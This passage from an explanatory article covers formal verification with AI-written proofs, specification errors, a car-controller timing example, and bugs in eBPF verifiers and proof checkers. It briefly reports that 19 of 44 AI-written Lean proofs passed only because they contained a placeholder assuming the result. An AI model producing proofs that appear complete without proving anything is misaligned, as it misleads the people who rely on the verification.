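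Others report similar results. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved, and the prover had to check 49,280 separate conditions. AI has also built verification tools. Vibecheck, developed over two months with Claude Code, came second in the neural network competition with 97 per cent of the winner's score.

Work on control systems is at an earlier stage. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes certificates, and either the proof checker Lean or an automatic solver for logic and arithmetic verifies them. This suits barrier certificates, which are hard to find but much easier to check, so the model can propose many wrong ones without harm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) sets out an agenda for using large AI models to test, verify and monitor machines with learned parts. Nobody seems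 to have published an AI-written proof about a complete robot. But if proofs keep taking less work to produce, the effort involved will soon no longer be a good reason to leave a brake controller or a drone's flight software unverified.

### A correct proof about the wrong car

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), which tests AI on proofs about seL4, says that writing a requirement and proving it are both very laborious, and addresses only the proving. A proof checker can't help much with the requirement because, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains, a Lean proof shows only that a statement follows from its assumptions. In one audit, 19 of 44 AI-written proofs that Lean had accepted contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. These placeholders are easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption a proof uses,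 but a wrong requirement is harder to catch. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, a function for deriving encryption keys passed every check with its parts in the wrong order, because nobody had specified the order.

Errors can also lie outside the proof. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested a verified file-compression program with many odd inputs. Over 105 million runs, the verified code had no memory errors, according to jmason.ie (2026). The tests did find two bugs. One was a missing requirement, which let an attacker stall the program, and the other was a memory error in the Lean software the program runs on. The xv6 team likewise found a bug in the formal description of the processor, which their proof relied on.

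Unlike a processor, a car's tyres, brakes and road surface have no exact design, so every proof about the car's motion assumes something about them. The proof for the car that may accelerate if the gap exceeds 36.0 metres also assumes that the controller runs every tenth of a second. Suppose an overloaded computer once takes three tenths, just after the car has started to accelerate with a gap of 36.1 metres. By the time the car brakes, it is travelling at 20.6 metres per second with 30 metres left, and it hits the obstacle at about 29 kilometres an hour. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about timing was false. If the model had allowed for three tenths, the rule would have required a gap of about 41.5 metres.

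Measuring the computer's delays might have prevented this, but more AI-written proofs wouldn't have. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed a partial remedy called ModelPlex, which turns a proved model into a runtime monitor that checks whether the real machine still matches the model. If it doesn't, the monitor can switch to braking, but by then it may be too late, and the monitor depends on the same sensors.

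### Checking the checker

Verification tools have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the neural network competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Most of the errors came from a last-minute bug in one unfinished tool, but the fourth-place tool made 94, and even the winner made one. Rounding causes some of the errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so an input very close to the limit may break a requirement on one computer and meet it on another. The organisers want each tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

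Many robots run Linux, whose eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel. The eBPF verifier inspects each program before it runs and rejects those that might, for example, write outside their own memory. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) describes the verifier as the main security boundary.

The verifier is conservative and sometimes rejects safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program with 800 bytes of storage. It writes *n* bytes, then at most 800 − *n* bytes directly after them, so it can never go past byte 800. But the verifier tracks the two numbers separately. Each could be anything from 0 to 800, so it calculates that the writes might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program. The quick calculation for the two-neuron network went wrong in the same way.

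Other researchers had proposed a way round this, and the patch series *bpf* presented it to Linux's developers for comment. When the verifier can't show that a program is safe, a tool outside the kernel supplies a proof, and a checker inside the kernel examines it. Nobody has to trust the tool, because the checker should reject a bad proof. But when Cai and colleagues tried to describe the checker formally, they found 13 bugs in its code, which is about 5,000 lines of C. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, and for some steps it accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied. Cai and colleagues showed that an attacker could use forged proofs to get unsafe programs into the kernel.

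These bugs were in the proposed addition, but the verifier that Linux already uses has had bugs too. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* reports 27 previously unknown ones across 16 versions of the kernel, all since fixed. Even a flawless verifier would miss many bugs, because it checks only low-level safety. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine kinds of bug that the verifier lets through, one of which leaked about 4 kilobytes of kernel memory at a time.

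Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement checker, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a proof only if the required condition holds. Keel rejects the forged proofs and is 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. This guarantee still depends on the eBPF verifier giving Keel the right condition to check, on the C compiler, and on the researchers' own descriptions of the C language and the kernel. Such descriptions can contain mistakes. For example, tests against Linux's own test suite revealed errors in the first version of another team's formal description of eBPF's instructions, according to SPLASH (2026), a programming conference.
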